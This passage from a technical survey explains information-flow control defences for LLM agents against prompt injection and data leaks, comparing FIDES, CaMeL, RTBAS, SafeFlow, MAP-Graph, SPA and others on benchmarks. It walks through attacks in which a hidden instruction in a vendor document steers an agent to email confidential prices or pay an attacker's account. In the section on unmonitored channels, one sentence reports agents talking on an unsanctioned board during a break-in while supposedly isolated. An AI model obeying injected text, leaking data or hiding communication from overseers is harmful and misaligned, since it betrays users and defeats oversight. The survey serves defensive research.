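The hidden instruction reaches only the isolated model, which cannot send anything and has not received the prices. The instruction could still spoil the summary, for instance by making the model return an empty one. But the planner chose the recipient without reading the document, so "to" is trusted. For such calls, Costa and colleagues suggest a policy that requires the decision to send and the recipient to be trusted, but allows untrusted text in the message. This email satisfies that policy, and its body contains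 nothing confidential.

But if the user wanted the offer compared with the company's own prices, the isolated model would need both variables, and its answer would be labeled (untrusted, confidential). Variables prevent label creep only from data that the task does not need.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals. Agents carry out office, travel, banking and Slack tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data. The table shows the percentage of user tasks completed with GPT-4o without attacks. The basic planner reads every tool result directly.

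| Planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, policy enforced | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, policy enforced | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The first two rows show how severely label creep can limit an agent. Enforcing the policy cut the basic planner's completion rate by about half in workspace tasks and by more than that in banking and Slack, but not in travel, where the policy allowed many tools to run in an untrusted context. FIDES recovered part of the loss elsewhere and completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner on average. It did worse in travel, where GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, FIDES's travel score rose from 41 to 68 percent and its average lead grew to 16 points. Both models date from 2024, so current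 ones may handle variables better.

Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES when neither had a policy. With the policy, they counted none against either. AgentDojo's automatic checker still reported three successes against FIDES, which they rejected after inspecting them. They had also marked as untrusted every field that any AgentDojo attack used, whereas a company labelling its own data would have no list of the fields that attacks would use. The tests used variables only to hide untrusted data, and left confidentiality to the policy checks.

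Many of the remaining failures came from tasks in which hidden data determines what to do next. Such tasks made up more than 40 percent of the banking and Slack tasks. In a typical banking task, the agent had to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Opening the file makes the context untrusted, so the policy blocks the resulting payment, as it should if nobody has vouched for the file.

### Writing the program first

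CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), fixes more of the plan in advance. A model writes a short program from the user's trusted request, and an interpreter, a piece of ordinary software, runs it line by line. For the example, the program might be:

```
offer = read_file("vendor_offer")
summary = ask_isolated_model("Summarise this offer", offer)
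send_email(to=dana, body=summary)
```

Each value carries a capability, a tag that helps determine what the program may do with the value. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments' capabilities against the policy. The vendor's document can influence the text in `summary`, but it cannot add a line to the program or change `dana`. The price list influences nothing because no line reads it.

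*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts CaMeL with a sandbox, which limits the systems an agent can reach. If the sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can use it to send out confidential data. CaMeL also checks where the data in each tool call came from.

CaMeL is less flexible because its program has to specify in advance what will be needed, while a FIDES planner chooses each step after seeing the visible part of the last result. Planning ahead works for summarising an offer, but it is much harder for a request such as "do everything on my to-do list", where the list determines which tools the agent needs.

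The programming language also affects how well the interpreter can track data. CaMeL uses a restricted form of Python, but *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that features such as exceptions, which make a program jump elsewhere when a step fails, prevent strong guarantees about where information can flow. For example, if one step fails only when the offer exceeds a certain price, whether the later email goes out reveals something about the price, even though the program copied no text. The paper recommends a purpose-built language with bounded loops and simple, explicit conditions.

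### Regenerating an answer from fewer inputs

A different approach lets the model read everything and then asks whether it needed to. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, use four steps:

1. Run the model on the request and all the documents to get an answer y.
2. For each lighter label L′, keep only the documents whose labels are at or below L′, and measure how well the model would predict y from those alone.
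3. Choose a label that passes this test and run the model again on the smaller set, which gives a new answer y′.
4. Return y′ with the label L′ and discard y.

The test in the second step uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. If the model gives the n tokens of y the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A label passes if removing the other documents raises the perplexity by no more than a chosen tolerance λ. Suppose every token has a probability of 0.8 with all the documents and 0.75 without the price list. The perplexity rises from 1.25 to about 1.33, which is within the tolerance of 0.2 that Siddiqui and colleagues used in their agent test. If the probability fell to 0.5 instead, the perplexity would be 2, so the label would fail.

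Searching by label takes fewer checks than searching every subset of documents. Fourteen documents have 16,384 possible subsets, but if there are only two labels, trusted and untrusted, one check is enough. When a label fails, the search also skips the lighter labels below it. Skipping them assumes that extra documents never make the answer harder to predict. This is not always true, so the search can miss the lightest acceptable label.

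In the benign run, the reader's summary is about as likely with or without the price list. The reader therefore writes a new summary from only the vendor's document and the request. This summary is labeled (untrusted, public), so the confidentiality rule no longer blocks the email to Dana. In the attacked run, the prices in the summary would be very unlikely without the price list, so the label fails and the email stays blocked. Even if the label passed by mistake, the new summary could not include prices from the list, because the model would not have received it. But the summary could still contain the attacker's address, because the hidden instruction is in the vendor's document. The "to" field therefore still needs its own check.

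#### Why the second answer can have a lighter label

The first answer must keep its heavy label even if it scores well, because a model that has read the price list could encode a price in its choice between two phrases that would both look likely without the list. The second answer comes from a run that received only the permitted documents, so its text cannot carry anything from the other documents through the model. This holds even if an attacker misled the search, because the system withholds the other documents from that run.

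But the choice of documents can still leak information, because the system chose L′ by testing y, which depended on every document. Suppose the system sends an email only when the price list proves unnecessary. If Dana knows this, she learns from receiving the email that the list made little difference to the summary, and not receiving it suggests the opposite. A run with k possible outcomes can reveal at most log₂ k bits this way, which is one bit in this example, but repeated requests can reveal more. An attacker could use the same channel to affect integrity, by writing an untrusted document that influences which trusted documents the final run uses.

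Siddiqui and colleagues mention a simpler procedure for cases where the label the output needs is known in advance. The application can skip the search and give the model only documents at or below that label. This closes the channel because the restricted documents can't affect the selection.

They tested their method on three datasets of their own, not on AgentDojo, using two sizes of Llama-2, an open model from Meta. One dataset contained 40 hand-written conversations with an agent, and the untrusted label was avoidable in 20 of them. The method removed the label in 17 of those 20 cases with the smaller model and 19 with the larger one. Asking the model which documents had influenced it worked in 9 and 16 cases, respectively.

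The gap was much wider on made-up personal records, where each question came with 14 documents. The perplexity search found exactly the right labels for 86 percent of the questions with both models, while asking the model did so for only 2 percent with the smaller model and 13 percent with the larger. These results suggest that systems such as Agent-Sentry that rely on an agent's report of its own sources may record the wrong ones, although newer models may report them more accurately.

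Lightening a label can also lose information. On a set of news articles, the smaller model dropped a source the answer needed in about 23 percent of the cases where it lightened the label. The system's labels were safe for the new answers, but the answers could be incomplete.

### Screening the context before each step

In RTBAS, a system built by Zhong and colleagues, a screener reads the history before the agent produces its next tool call and picks out the regions that the next step appears to need. RTBAS joins the labels of those regions, then removes everything whose label is not at or below the join. The agent's model proposes a call based on what remains. If that call breaks the policy under the joined label, RTBAS asks the user whether to proceed.

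For the benign summary, a good screener would pick the instruction and the vendor's document. The join of their labels is (untrusted, public), so RTBAS would remove the price list before the reader wrote anything.

Zhong and colleagues tried two screeners. The first is another language model acting as a judge, which reads the history with each region marked and lists the relevant regions. The second uses attention scores, which measure how strongly a model's output relates to each part of its input. After the agent drafts its next message, a small open model, Phi-3-Mini, computes attention scores for the draft, and a small neural network uses them to decide whether each region is relevant. Because Phi-3-Mini didn't write the draft, its scores are at best indirect evidence of what influenced the draft.

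A screener's mistake does not let restricted text through under a less restrictive label, because RTBAS removes any text above the chosen label. The screener can still select too much text, which leads to unnecessary requests for confirmation, or too little, which can leave the agent without information it needs. Because the screener reads the whole history, its selection can also leak information in the same way as the search by Siddiqui and colleagues.

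On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy across 629 combinations of user task and attack. One attack did not violate the policy because the injected text was in material labelled as the user's own writing. Compared with having no defence, RTBAS reduced task completion under attack by less than 1 percent with the model judge and 3 percent with attention scores. Without attacks, the reductions were 10 and 7.4 percent. The drop was much larger in Slack, where the agent completed only 22 percent of tasks with the judge and 33 percent with attention scores. Many Slack tasks require acting on text from untrusted websites, and the test skipped any call that would have needed the user's confirmation.

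These completion rates are not directly comparable with those for FIDES, because the two teams labelled the data differently and enforced different policies. The attention screener may also have had an advantage, since Zhong and colleagues trained it on 40 test cases from AgentDojo itself. Both screeners roughly doubled the running time of banking tasks.

A second test used 37 hand-made cases involving private data. Asking the user to confirm every call led to unnecessary requests in 11 cases. With the model judge, RTBAS made 3 unnecessary requests, but in 4 cases it silently withheld data when it should have asked.

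### Who may relax a label

All these remedies avoid restrictive labels by keeping data away from some part of the system. When restricted data has to reach the action, someone must relax its label. Declassification is the deliberate, authorised relaxation of a confidentiality label, as when the company decides that Dana may see one price from the list. Endorsement is the same for an integrity label, as when the user checks and approves an address in the vendor's document.

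*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts labels, and the software that spreads and enforces them, as part of the trusted base on which a system's security depends. Therefore, only the people who set the policy, or a rule they wrote in advance, should be able to relax a label. Text in an untrusted document saying that a security team has approved it should not be enough to relax that document's label.

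Integrity also matters for declassification. Costa and colleagues discuss a rule called robust declassification, which lets a system release confidential data only if untrusted data did not influence the decision. If the user asks the company's agent to send Dana the prices, and the planner has read nothing untrusted, the system can treat the disclosure as intended. In the attacked run, the vendor's document prompted the disclosure, so the rule blocks it.

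Asking the user is the most flexible kind of endorsement. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a user asking an agent to look up a cake recipe and buy the special ingredients. The shopping list has to come from an untrusted website, and the user can check it before the agent orders anything. But people who receive too many confirmation requests may approve them without reading, so confirmation works best when it is rare and shows the exact values involved.

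A trusted source can also endorse information by repeating it. In an example from Siddiqui and colleagues, a university user finds a command on an untrusted website, and the IT department later confirms it. The system can then regenerate its answer from the department's message alone and label that answer trusted.

FIDES has a more automatic option, which limits how much an untrusted document can contribute. The planner can require the isolated model to answer with yes or no, or with one item from a fixed list, and FIDES records this type alongside the label. A policy may then let the planner act on an untrusted yes-or-no answer, since such an answer cannot contain a hidden instruction. For example, the planner could ask whether any of three emails contains a meeting request, and create a calendar entry only if the answer is yes.

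The version of FIDES that Costa and colleagues tested did not include this feature. Even a small answer can do harm. If the question is "Has the finance team approved this invoice?", a single false yes could release a payment. Twenty yes-or-no answers can together distinguish more than a million possibilities, but the label on their combination is still "yes or no", because joining two such types gives the same type again.

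A system could let a model read untrusted text and decide whether to trust it. Costa and colleagues mention marking a document as trusted after a classifier finds no injected instructions, but warn that relying on such judgements can weaken the guarantees. Chinaei objects more generally that if the model under attack also checks provenance or policy compliance, an attack that deceives the model can defeat the check too. A separate judge is less exposed, but the attacker's text may contain instructions for it too.

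The damage a deceived judge can do depends on its job. In RTBAS, the judge only chooses which regions the agent needs, and the system removes everything above the resulting label. If an attacker deceives it, the agent may lose useful information or the user may face extra requests, but the vendor's document remains untrusted. A judge that can endorse documents could relabel the vendor's document as trusted, and the attacker's address would then pass the check on "to".

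## Following influence across agents, shared memory and sessions

The trace of what influenced an action can be lost when agents divide up work. In the example, the mail agent receives only the reader agent's summary, not the vendor's document or the price list, and the summary's wording may not reveal where its content came from. The monitor can treat the email as untrusted and confidential only if some software carried those labels over from the reader agent.

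| Break | How it could happen in the example | What has to travel |
|---|---|---|
| A summary replaces its sources | The mail agent receives e5 but neither file | The join of the labels on everything the writer had read, and references to those items |
| A sub-agent returns only a conclusion | The reader compares the two files and reports "the offer is good value" | The same labels and references as for a full summary |
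| An agent writes memory on one day and reads it on another | The coordinator saves the vendor's bank details on Monday and uses them on Thursday | The labels and references, stored with the value and restored when an agent reads it |
| Agents use a channel that nobody instrumented | The reader leaves the prices in a shared folder that the monitor does not cover | Nothing can travel until software records the channel or closes it |

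### What a message has to carry

A one-line conclusion needs the same labels as a long summary. The reader agent needed both files to conclude "The offer is good value", but that sentence contains no text from either file, so value matching would find no source for it. FORGE would still link the conclusion to everything in the agent's context window.

Influence also passes between a parent agent and its sub-agents. *Metis* (2026) describes a control layer for tool-using agents that gives each sub-agent a restricted set of tools. It warns that untrusted content can still pass from the parent's tool results into the sub-agent's prompt, and from the sub-agent's answer into something the parent later writes. Tool restrictions limit what a sub-agent can do but don't show what influenced it.

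The user's request can also get lost when one agent delegates to another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how a coordinator may pass on only part of the user's task, and the sub-agent may then call a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. In the example, the mail agent has the original request (e1) in its context window. If it had only the coordinator's message, "send this to the contact", the message would not show that the user had named Dana. A message that delegates work therefore needs a reference to the original request, so that the monitor can look up what the user asked for.

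*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it matters that labels pass between agents. The SafeFlow system targets harmful tasks that an attacker has split into harmless-looking steps. For example, one agent reads a password, another rewords the text around it, and a third emails the result. SafeFlow uses seven labels: two for protected sources, four for risky actions such as sending data outside, and one for attempts to override the agents' instructions. It copies the active labels along every edge for a delegation, message, rewrite or summary. It holds back irreversible actions until it has checked the whole path leading to them.

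On four benchmarks of harmful agent tasks, attacks succeeded in 69.3 percent of cases on average without a defence and in 12.7 percent with SafeFlow. When Dai and colleagues let only three of the seven labels cross between steps, the attack success rate rose to 22.8 percent, although each agent could still detect a risky action as well as before. SafeFlow recovered the path from protected source to risky action in 63.5 percent of harmful runs when it reconstructed the context of a step from local information only, and in 89.2 percent when it could use the full history.

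SafeFlow's rules are fixed, but a language model assigns the initial labels and reconstructs the context, so an attack can succeed when the model misses a risk. An attack can also succeed when the graph is missing an edge. The model can also read the attacker's text, and when Dai and colleagues planted false claims of authorisation in retrieved documents, attack success rose from 12.7 to 15.4 percent.

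### When the models carry the record themselves

A simpler design would put the provenance record in the message text and ask each agent to pass it on. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested this with claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. They chose claims that the available evidence neither supports nor contradicts and sent each one through a chain of five agents. Each agent had to write "a concise verified summary" for the next, although none received new evidence.

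In one set of runs, each agent received only the previous agent's text. In the other, it also received the claim's support status, source, evidence and history, and had to return them in a fixed format. Some chains used the same model for all five agents, and others used five different models in a fixed order. All were small open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the results after the fifth agent, which an automatic classifier scored.

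| Chain | Record passed on | Claims with the same meaning as the original (%) | Statements with no support in the claim or evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | no | 62.7 | 31.1 |
| Same model | yes | 97.0 | 2.1 |
| Five models | no | 31.3 | 59.0 |
| Five models | yes | 95.7 | 2.9 |

Without the record, agents added details to claims and sometimes reversed them. After claims had passed through five different models, about a fifth of the outputs contradicted the original. With the record, agents preserved nearly all the claims. Part of this gain may come from the format, because an agent is less likely to rewrite a claim that it receives and must return in a separate field. Cao and Dou leave separating the effects of the framework's components to future work.

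The record survived less well than the claims. In the same-model chains, between 84.3 and 93.6 percent of outputs at each stage reproduced the full record correctly. These figures compare each output with what that agent had just received, so they don't show exactly how many records stayed intact from start to finish, but the share must be between 52 and 84 percent. The upper limit is the lowest rate for a single stage. The lower limit assumes that no chain failed more than once, in which case the failures at the five stages add up to 48 percent of chains. In the mixed chain, Mistral 7B reproduced the full record in only 64.6 percent of cases at the fourth stage. Granite then scored 99.9 percent at the fifth, but that doesn't show whether the record it received was correct.

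A security label that disappears in one message out of ten is of little use to a monitor, because an attacker can keep trying until the label is lost. Ordinary software therefore has to attach the provenance record outside the text that the models write, as FORGE does with its events. Giving the models a copy may still help them preserve a claim's meaning.

### How the layout of agents spreads labels

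Even when agents pass on every label correctly, the route a message takes affects how far the labels spread. Any agent that reads a confidential message is itself labelled confidential, even if it only forwards the message. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) measured this spread in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, using a simulator with no language model. Each simulated agent was labelled low or high sensitivity, and moved permanently to high once it received anything labelled high.

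Each simulated task was a directed graph of tool calls, in which an edge from one call to another meant that the second needed the first one's output. The simulator drew about as many edges as calls, placing them at random, and randomly assigned the calls to agents. It then marked a chosen number of calls as sensitive, ran the calls in an order that respected the edges, and sent each output along the shortest route to the agent that needed it. Most of the experiments used 1,000 tasks of 20 calls, and the simulator sampled up to 10,000 possible orders for each task.

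Gregory and colleagues define the utility loss of a task τ on a layout G as

L(τ, G) = (tool calls that introduce or run with the high label) / (all tool calls).

Some loss is unavoidable, because the sensitive calls themselves count. To find the avoidable part, they compare each layout with G_min, an ideal layout that directly links exactly those agents that need each other's outputs for the task:

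L_excess(τ, G) = L(τ, G) − L(τ, G_min).

An invented task shows where the excess comes from. The reader agent opens the price list and passes a price to the mail agent, which sends it to a colleague. Then a calendar agent looks up a free date and passes it to a booking agent, which reserves a room. With direct links, two of the four calls are sensitive, so the loss is 0.5. If every message goes through the coordinator, the coordinator becomes confidential when it forwards the price. The date then passes through the coordinator and picks up the label, so the room booking also counts as sensitive. The loss rises to 0.75, an excess of 0.25.

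The following table gives the excess loss for five tool-using agents when 4 of the 20 calls were sensitive.

| Layout | Links between agents | Excess loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mesh | Every agent to every other | 0 |
| Ring | Each agent to two neighbours | about 3 |
| Hierarchy | Through two managers and a supervisor | about 4 |
| Star | Through one orchestrator | about 5 |

The simulator also ran five random layouts, which linked each pair of agents with a set probability between 0.1 and 0.5. Across all nine layouts, those with a larger share of the possible links almost always had smaller utility losses (Spearman rank correlation of −0.96). Loss also rose with the average number of steps between agents, with a correlation of 0.87 when ten calls were sensitive.

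The correlation shows how consistent the pattern is, but the layouts differed by only a few percentage points, on top of the loss of at least 20 percent that four sensitive calls cause in any layout. The correlation also rests on nine layouts, with one sampled graph for each random setting. Gregory and colleagues suggest that a random layout with a link probability of 0.3 can perform nearly as well as a mesh while using 70 percent fewer links. But their five-agent sample at that setting happened to contain 70 percent of the mesh's links, so its good result doesn't show that a sparse network would do as well.

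Adding agents reduced the loss, because each extra context window keeps some calls apart from the sensitive data. But it also creates more links to monitor, from 10 in a mesh of 5 agents to 190 in a mesh of 20. Gregory and colleagues use the number of links as a rough measure of enforcement overhead.

Grouping the sensitive tools helped in every layout. For instance, if one agent makes all the banking calls, the others have less contact with financial data. But the excess loss grew in layouts such as the star and the ring, because grouping helped the ideal layout even more. Even the ideal layout had a substantial loss, so arranging agents well cannot replace authorised ways of relaxing labels.

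Utility loss only approximates lost usefulness, because it counts every call made under the high label. A real policy might allow many of those calls, and a blocked agent might find another way to finish its task. The simulation also assumes that an agent must read whatever it forwards. A coordinator that forwarded only a variable's name, as a FIDES planner can, would not take on the label of the variable's value.

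### Shared memory

Agents can also influence one another without exchanging messages, by writing to and reading from a shared store. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MAP-Graph*, point out that a search of such a store finds the most relevant record, which the agent may not be allowed to use. A summary in the store may be based on a private file without mentioning it.

MAP-Graph tracks which sources and earlier records each new record came from. Only agents with access to all of a record's sources may read it. Suppose all three agents in the example may read the vendor's document, but only the coordinator and the reader may read the price list. If the reader saves a summary based on both, the mail agent cannot retrieve it.

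Among the records that an agent may read, MAP-Graph ranks each record m for a query q from agent a by

Score(m, q, a) = s(m, q) × ρ(m, a),

where s measures how close the record is in meaning to the query and ρ is its path trust, a number from 0 to 1 computed from its recorded history. Path trust is a product of several factors. An untrusted source anywhere in the history multiplies it by 0.25, a private source by 0.45 and a revoked source by 0.15. The reader's summary has an untrusted and a private source, so its path trust cannot exceed about 0.13, even with the best values for all the other factors.

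MAP-Graph checks the evidence again when an agent proposes an action, because evidence that is good enough for an answer may be too weak for a payment. It requires a path trust of at least 0.30 for an answer, 0.60 for most actions and 0.85 for high-risk ones. It also blocks any high-risk action that relies on a record with an untrusted, private or revoked source in its history.

These rules are weak when provenance is missing. If a record derived from a message has no known sources, every agent in the task may read it. Its source trust defaults to 0.80, which gives a path trust of roughly 0.7. A record whose sources the software failed to note could therefore support a medium-risk action, but not a high-risk one.

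Wang and colleagues tested MAP-Graph on 2,700 synthetic tasks with four agents running on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Agents took impermissible actions in 1.5 percent of tasks with MAP-Graph, and in 20.8 percent with a baseline that kept the same kinds of labels on each record but ignored the record's ancestors. This supports tracing influence back past the nearest record. The tasks supplied the sources' labels, so the test did not show whether a company could label its own data correctly.

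Checking only the final action is not enough, because the check comes too late to stop an agent from reading forbidden records. When Wang and colleagues removed the permission filter, every observed attempt to read a forbidden record succeeded, although the final check still stopped most bad actions. Impermissible actions almost disappeared, and the share of tasks handled successfully rose slightly, from 95.0 to 96.0 percent.

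Permissions can also change after an agent has written a record. If the company withdraws access to the price list, MAP-Graph marks the records derived from it and restricts their use, but keeps them for later audits. It blocked all 450 test cases of this kind.

### From one session to the next

MAP-Graph clears its graph after each task, so these tests do not cover memory that an agent writes on one day and reads on another. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case with NeuroTaint, a tool that searches the logs of agent runs for paths from sources to sinks. Each node in its graph is a tool call with its arguments, labels and session.

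One test case uses Mem0, an open-source memory system for agents. On the first day, an agent saves a confidential forecast that a project will earn $84.6 million. On the fourth day, the user asks for an operations report, and the agent retrieves the forecast and includes the figure in the report. Each session looks harmless by itself because saving and retrieving notes are both ordinary operations.

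NeuroTaint stores the labels in a metadata field beside the saved note and writes the whole graph to disk when the session ends. On the fourth day, it loads the graph and restores the retrieved note's original labels. The path then runs from the confidential document through the saved note to the report.

An agent may retrieve a note without using it, so NeuroTaint does not count a restored label alone as a finding. When the agent calls a sink such as the report tool, NeuroTaint searches the call's arguments for traces of the source. If it finds none, it uses a language model to judge whether the agent would have made the same call without the source. Cai and colleagues designed NeuroTaint for audits after the fact, so it can reconstruct how the forecast reached the report but would not have stopped the report.

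*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) uses stored labels to block actions. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and keep the details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday the user writes, "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday." The agent needs to know that a saved invoice exists, but if the planning model reads the invoice again, any instructions hidden in it could influence the model again.

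SPA therefore splits each saved result into three parts:

- **Value:** the data itself, such as the account number, which the planner never receives.
- **Label:** the confidentiality and integrity of the value.
- **Description:** the type of data, what it represents and which request produced it, which is all that the planner reads.

The planner wrote most of the description on Monday, before any tool had run, so the invoice could not add text to it. On Tuesday the planner uses the description to write a complete plan for retrieving the invoice and making the payment. Software checks the plan against the stored labels before any step runs. A summary of the invoice keeps the invoice's low integrity.

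In this example, the check rejects the payment if the policy requires a trusted account number. That stops the attack, but it would also block payment of a genuine invoice from the same source. Girrens and Wang measured this effect on AgentDojo-MQ, their version of the AgentDojo benchmark with linked requests. With label checks, 0.2 percent of attacks succeeded, but the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack fell from 62.5 to 35.3 percent. Most of this loss came from plans that used untrusted data in actions requiring trusted data. Memory caused little of it, since later requests still retrieved an earlier result in 89.9 percent of cases where one was available, compared with 95.4 percent without the checks.

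### Channels outside the record

All these systems depend on software that handles each message or record as it passes. *Agentic AI Defense* (2026) shows this in a simple test. One agent read an untrusted instruction and passed it to another, which tried to make a sensitive tool call. When the message went through the monitored channel, its label went with it and the monitor blocked the call. The system's guarantee did not cover messages sent through an unmonitored side channel.

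Agents can communicate without a dedicated messaging tool by leaving text for each other in a shared file, a calendar entry or a code comment. In August 2026, the evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another.

If the monitor can record every write to and read from a shared resource, such as a folder, it can give each version of a file a node and a label, as PACE does. Otherwise, the operator has to prevent access, for example by giving each agent its own file system and closing all unneeded network connections. *Metis*, by contrast, lets sub-agents share a host with their parent, and notes that this is weaker than running them as isolated processes.

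### Agents run by different organisations

Within one company, a single operator can instrument every agent and decide what the labels mean. Suppose instead that the vendor's own agent sends the document, labelled "trusted". Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, observe that a sender may hide, drop or fake the information the receiver needs to enforce its policy. They suggest that organisations agree in advance on labels the receiver can verify, but leave the design to future work.

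In the meantime, a cautious receiver can join the sender's label with its own default label for that sender:

label on arrival = sender's label ⊕ receiver's default for that sender.

If the vendor marks its document (trusted, public) and the company's default for outside documents is (untrusted, public), the result is (untrusted, public). The vendor can add a restriction, for instance by marking the document confidential, but cannot remove one. However, a careless or hostile sender could mark everything confidential and cause the receiver's monitor to block ordinary work.

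The vendor's record can carry a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given text and that anyone with the matching public key can check. A valid signature shows that someone with the vendor's key signed the record and that nobody has changed it since. The label could still be wrong, and the vendor's agent could still have followed a hidden instruction. *Agentic AI Defense* notes that authenticity "cannot stand in for a dependency that was never recorded".

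Wang and colleagues' survey of agent provenance treats how a record was produced and how well it is protected against changes as separate attributes. Few of the systems they reviewed reported tamper-evident records. A signature can also remain valid after the reason for trusting its owner is gone. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) considers the case where an agent's credential is still valid but the security of an agent further up the chain has deteriorated. It proposes passing such security events along the chain in both directions, so that downstream agents can lose permissions before their credentials expire.

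Other proposals attach permissions to the chain. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes tokens that combine an agent's identity, permissions and provenance, and the permissions narrow at each delegation. It cautions that only a few early sources share this design idea. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) adds that the organisation that owns the data should decide whether a recipient may hand it to a sub-agent, and how much that sub-agent may access. Its design, which nobody has yet evaluated, gives the sub-agent proof of its identity and lineage instead of a token that carries rights.

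Such a limit restricts what the sub-agent can request from the owner. *Subjects, Not Authors* acknowledges that the limit does not restrict what the sub-agent receives from its parent, which may already have the data in its context window. Similarly, Tran and colleagues concede that their design offers no visibility or control once data has left the company. If the email to Dana includes a price marked confidential, her firm's agents will follow the label only if the firm has chosen to enforce it.

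## Influence on decisions that leaves no copied data

A label can follow data between messages and memory records because software handles the data at each step. But data can also influence a decision without appearing in the resulting action. Suppose the company's software contains this ordinary rule:

```
if own_price > 4000:
    book_meeting(with=dana)
else:
    send_email(to=dana, body="Thank you")
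```

Neither message contains a price, but if Dana knows the rule, she can tell from the message she receives whether the company charges more than 4,000 euros. This is an implicit flow, because the price determined which action the program took even though the program never copied the price.

An agent can create the same kind of flow without anyone writing a rule. Suppose the user asks the mail agent to follow up with Dana in whatever way seems best. The mail agent reads a summary of the vendor's offer and the price list, and books a meeting instead of sending an email. Untrusted text can also influence which action an agent chooses. Cai and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a certain tool if an email contains "urgent". Anyone who can email that agent can trigger the tool, even if the tool call contains nothing from the email.

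Value matching finds no trace of the price list in the meeting request. Dana's address came from the user, and the choice of tool is not a value the software can look up. PACE has this limit by design, because Li and colleagues exclude control edges from the paths its monitor tries to cut.

A may-depend edge from the whole context covers the choice of tool, because whichever tool the mail agent calls, the call receives the label (untrusted, confidential). But the call would receive the same label if the agent had ignored both files and would have booked the meeting without them, so this coverage causes label creep.

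### Labelling the point of control

Ordinary programs have a more precise remedy, which Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, trace to work by Dorothy and Peter Denning in 1977. The system keeps a label for the program's current point of control, known as the program-counter label or pc. When the program reaches an if-statement whose condition has the label ℓ, the steps inside both branches run under

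pc′ = pc ⊕ ℓ.

A step that uses the values x₁ to xₙ then receives the label

pc′ ⊕ label(x₁) ⊕ … ⊕ label(xₙ).

In the rule above, the condition reads a confidential price, so both the meeting request and the email become confidential, even though Dana's address is public. A policy against sending confidential data to outsiders blocks either one. After the if-statement, pc returns to its earlier value, so later steps are unaffected.

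SPA applies this method to a complete plan before any tool runs. Girrens and Wang check both branches under the condition's label, because the checker cannot determine which branch the program will take. They treat loops the same way. If a plan sends one message for each item in a confidential list, the number of messages reveals the length of the list, so every step in the loop takes the list's label. SPA's planning language allows only simple comparisons as conditions, which makes it easy to identify the data behind each decision.

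On the standard AgentDojo benchmark, turning on SPA's label checks reduced task completion in the absence of attacks from 53.0 to 29.0 percent. The cause was mostly the same as on AgentDojo-MQ, and the results don't show how much of the drop came from the labels on conditions and loops.

CaMeL also keeps a control-point label, but updates it while the program runs. Garby and colleagues found that this leaves a gap, because a monitor that follows only the branch taken cannot label a variable that the other branch would have changed. Consider this program, in which `a` and `b` start out public:

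```
a = True
b = True
if own_price > 4000: a = False
if a: b = False
if b: send_email(to=dana, body="Thank you")
```

| Price | `a` after line 3 | `b` after line 4 | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 4,000 | False, confidential | True, public | sent |
| 4,000 or below | True, public | False, public | not sent |

The email reveals the price range even though `b` is public in both runs. When the price is high, the program skips the assignment to `b`, so the monitor does not label `b`. Jeffrey Fenton described this problem in 1974. SPA avoids it because once a branch ends, a plan cannot use values created inside it.

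Garby and colleagues found a second gap in CaMeL, outside the part that tracks labels. When a program fails, CaMeL's surrounding code prompts the model for a new one and tries again. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on confidential data, so each attempt can reveal one bit. CaMeL censors the error messages to limit this leak, but without a formal guarantee.

### Branches inside a model

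To use a control-point label, the software must be able to see a branch's condition and where the branch ends. It can see neither when the mail agent's model chooses between an email and a meeting. The model computes that choice from the whole context window, and no line in the computation tests only the price. The software therefore has to treat all of the context as the condition unless it can show that some of it did not matter.

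Costa and colleagues give a model's response the joined labels of its input. This is in effect a control-point label whose condition is the entire context window. Unlike the label on an if-statement, it does not stop applying when a branch ends.

A system can make some of these decisions visible again. The plan could send an isolated model the question "Is the offer cheaper than our own product?", store the answer in a variable, and branch on that variable. The model's reasoning remains hidden, but its answer becomes a labelled value, and SPA can apply that label to both branches. This works only if the planner can identify the relevant question in advance. If the user just asks the agent to follow up as appropriate, the planner may not predict that prices will influence the choice.

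### Noninterference

The strongest standard for judging these systems is noninterference. A system satisfies it if changing the secret cannot change anything an observer can see. For integrity, the corresponding requirement is that changing the untrusted input cannot change any output labelled trusted.

A model may give different answers to the same input because it samples its output at random. The comparison must therefore be between probabilities. Li and colleagues state the condition as a bound. In simplified notation, for every context c and every pair of secrets s₀ and s₁,

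d(P(c, s₀), P(c, s₁)) ≤ δ.

P(c, s) is the probability distribution of everything the agent sends out when the context is c and the secret is s. The number δ is the largest difference the system tolerates, and zero means that the secret has no visible effect at all. A common choice for the distance d is

d(P, Q) = ½ × the sum over all outputs x of |P(x) − Q(x)|.

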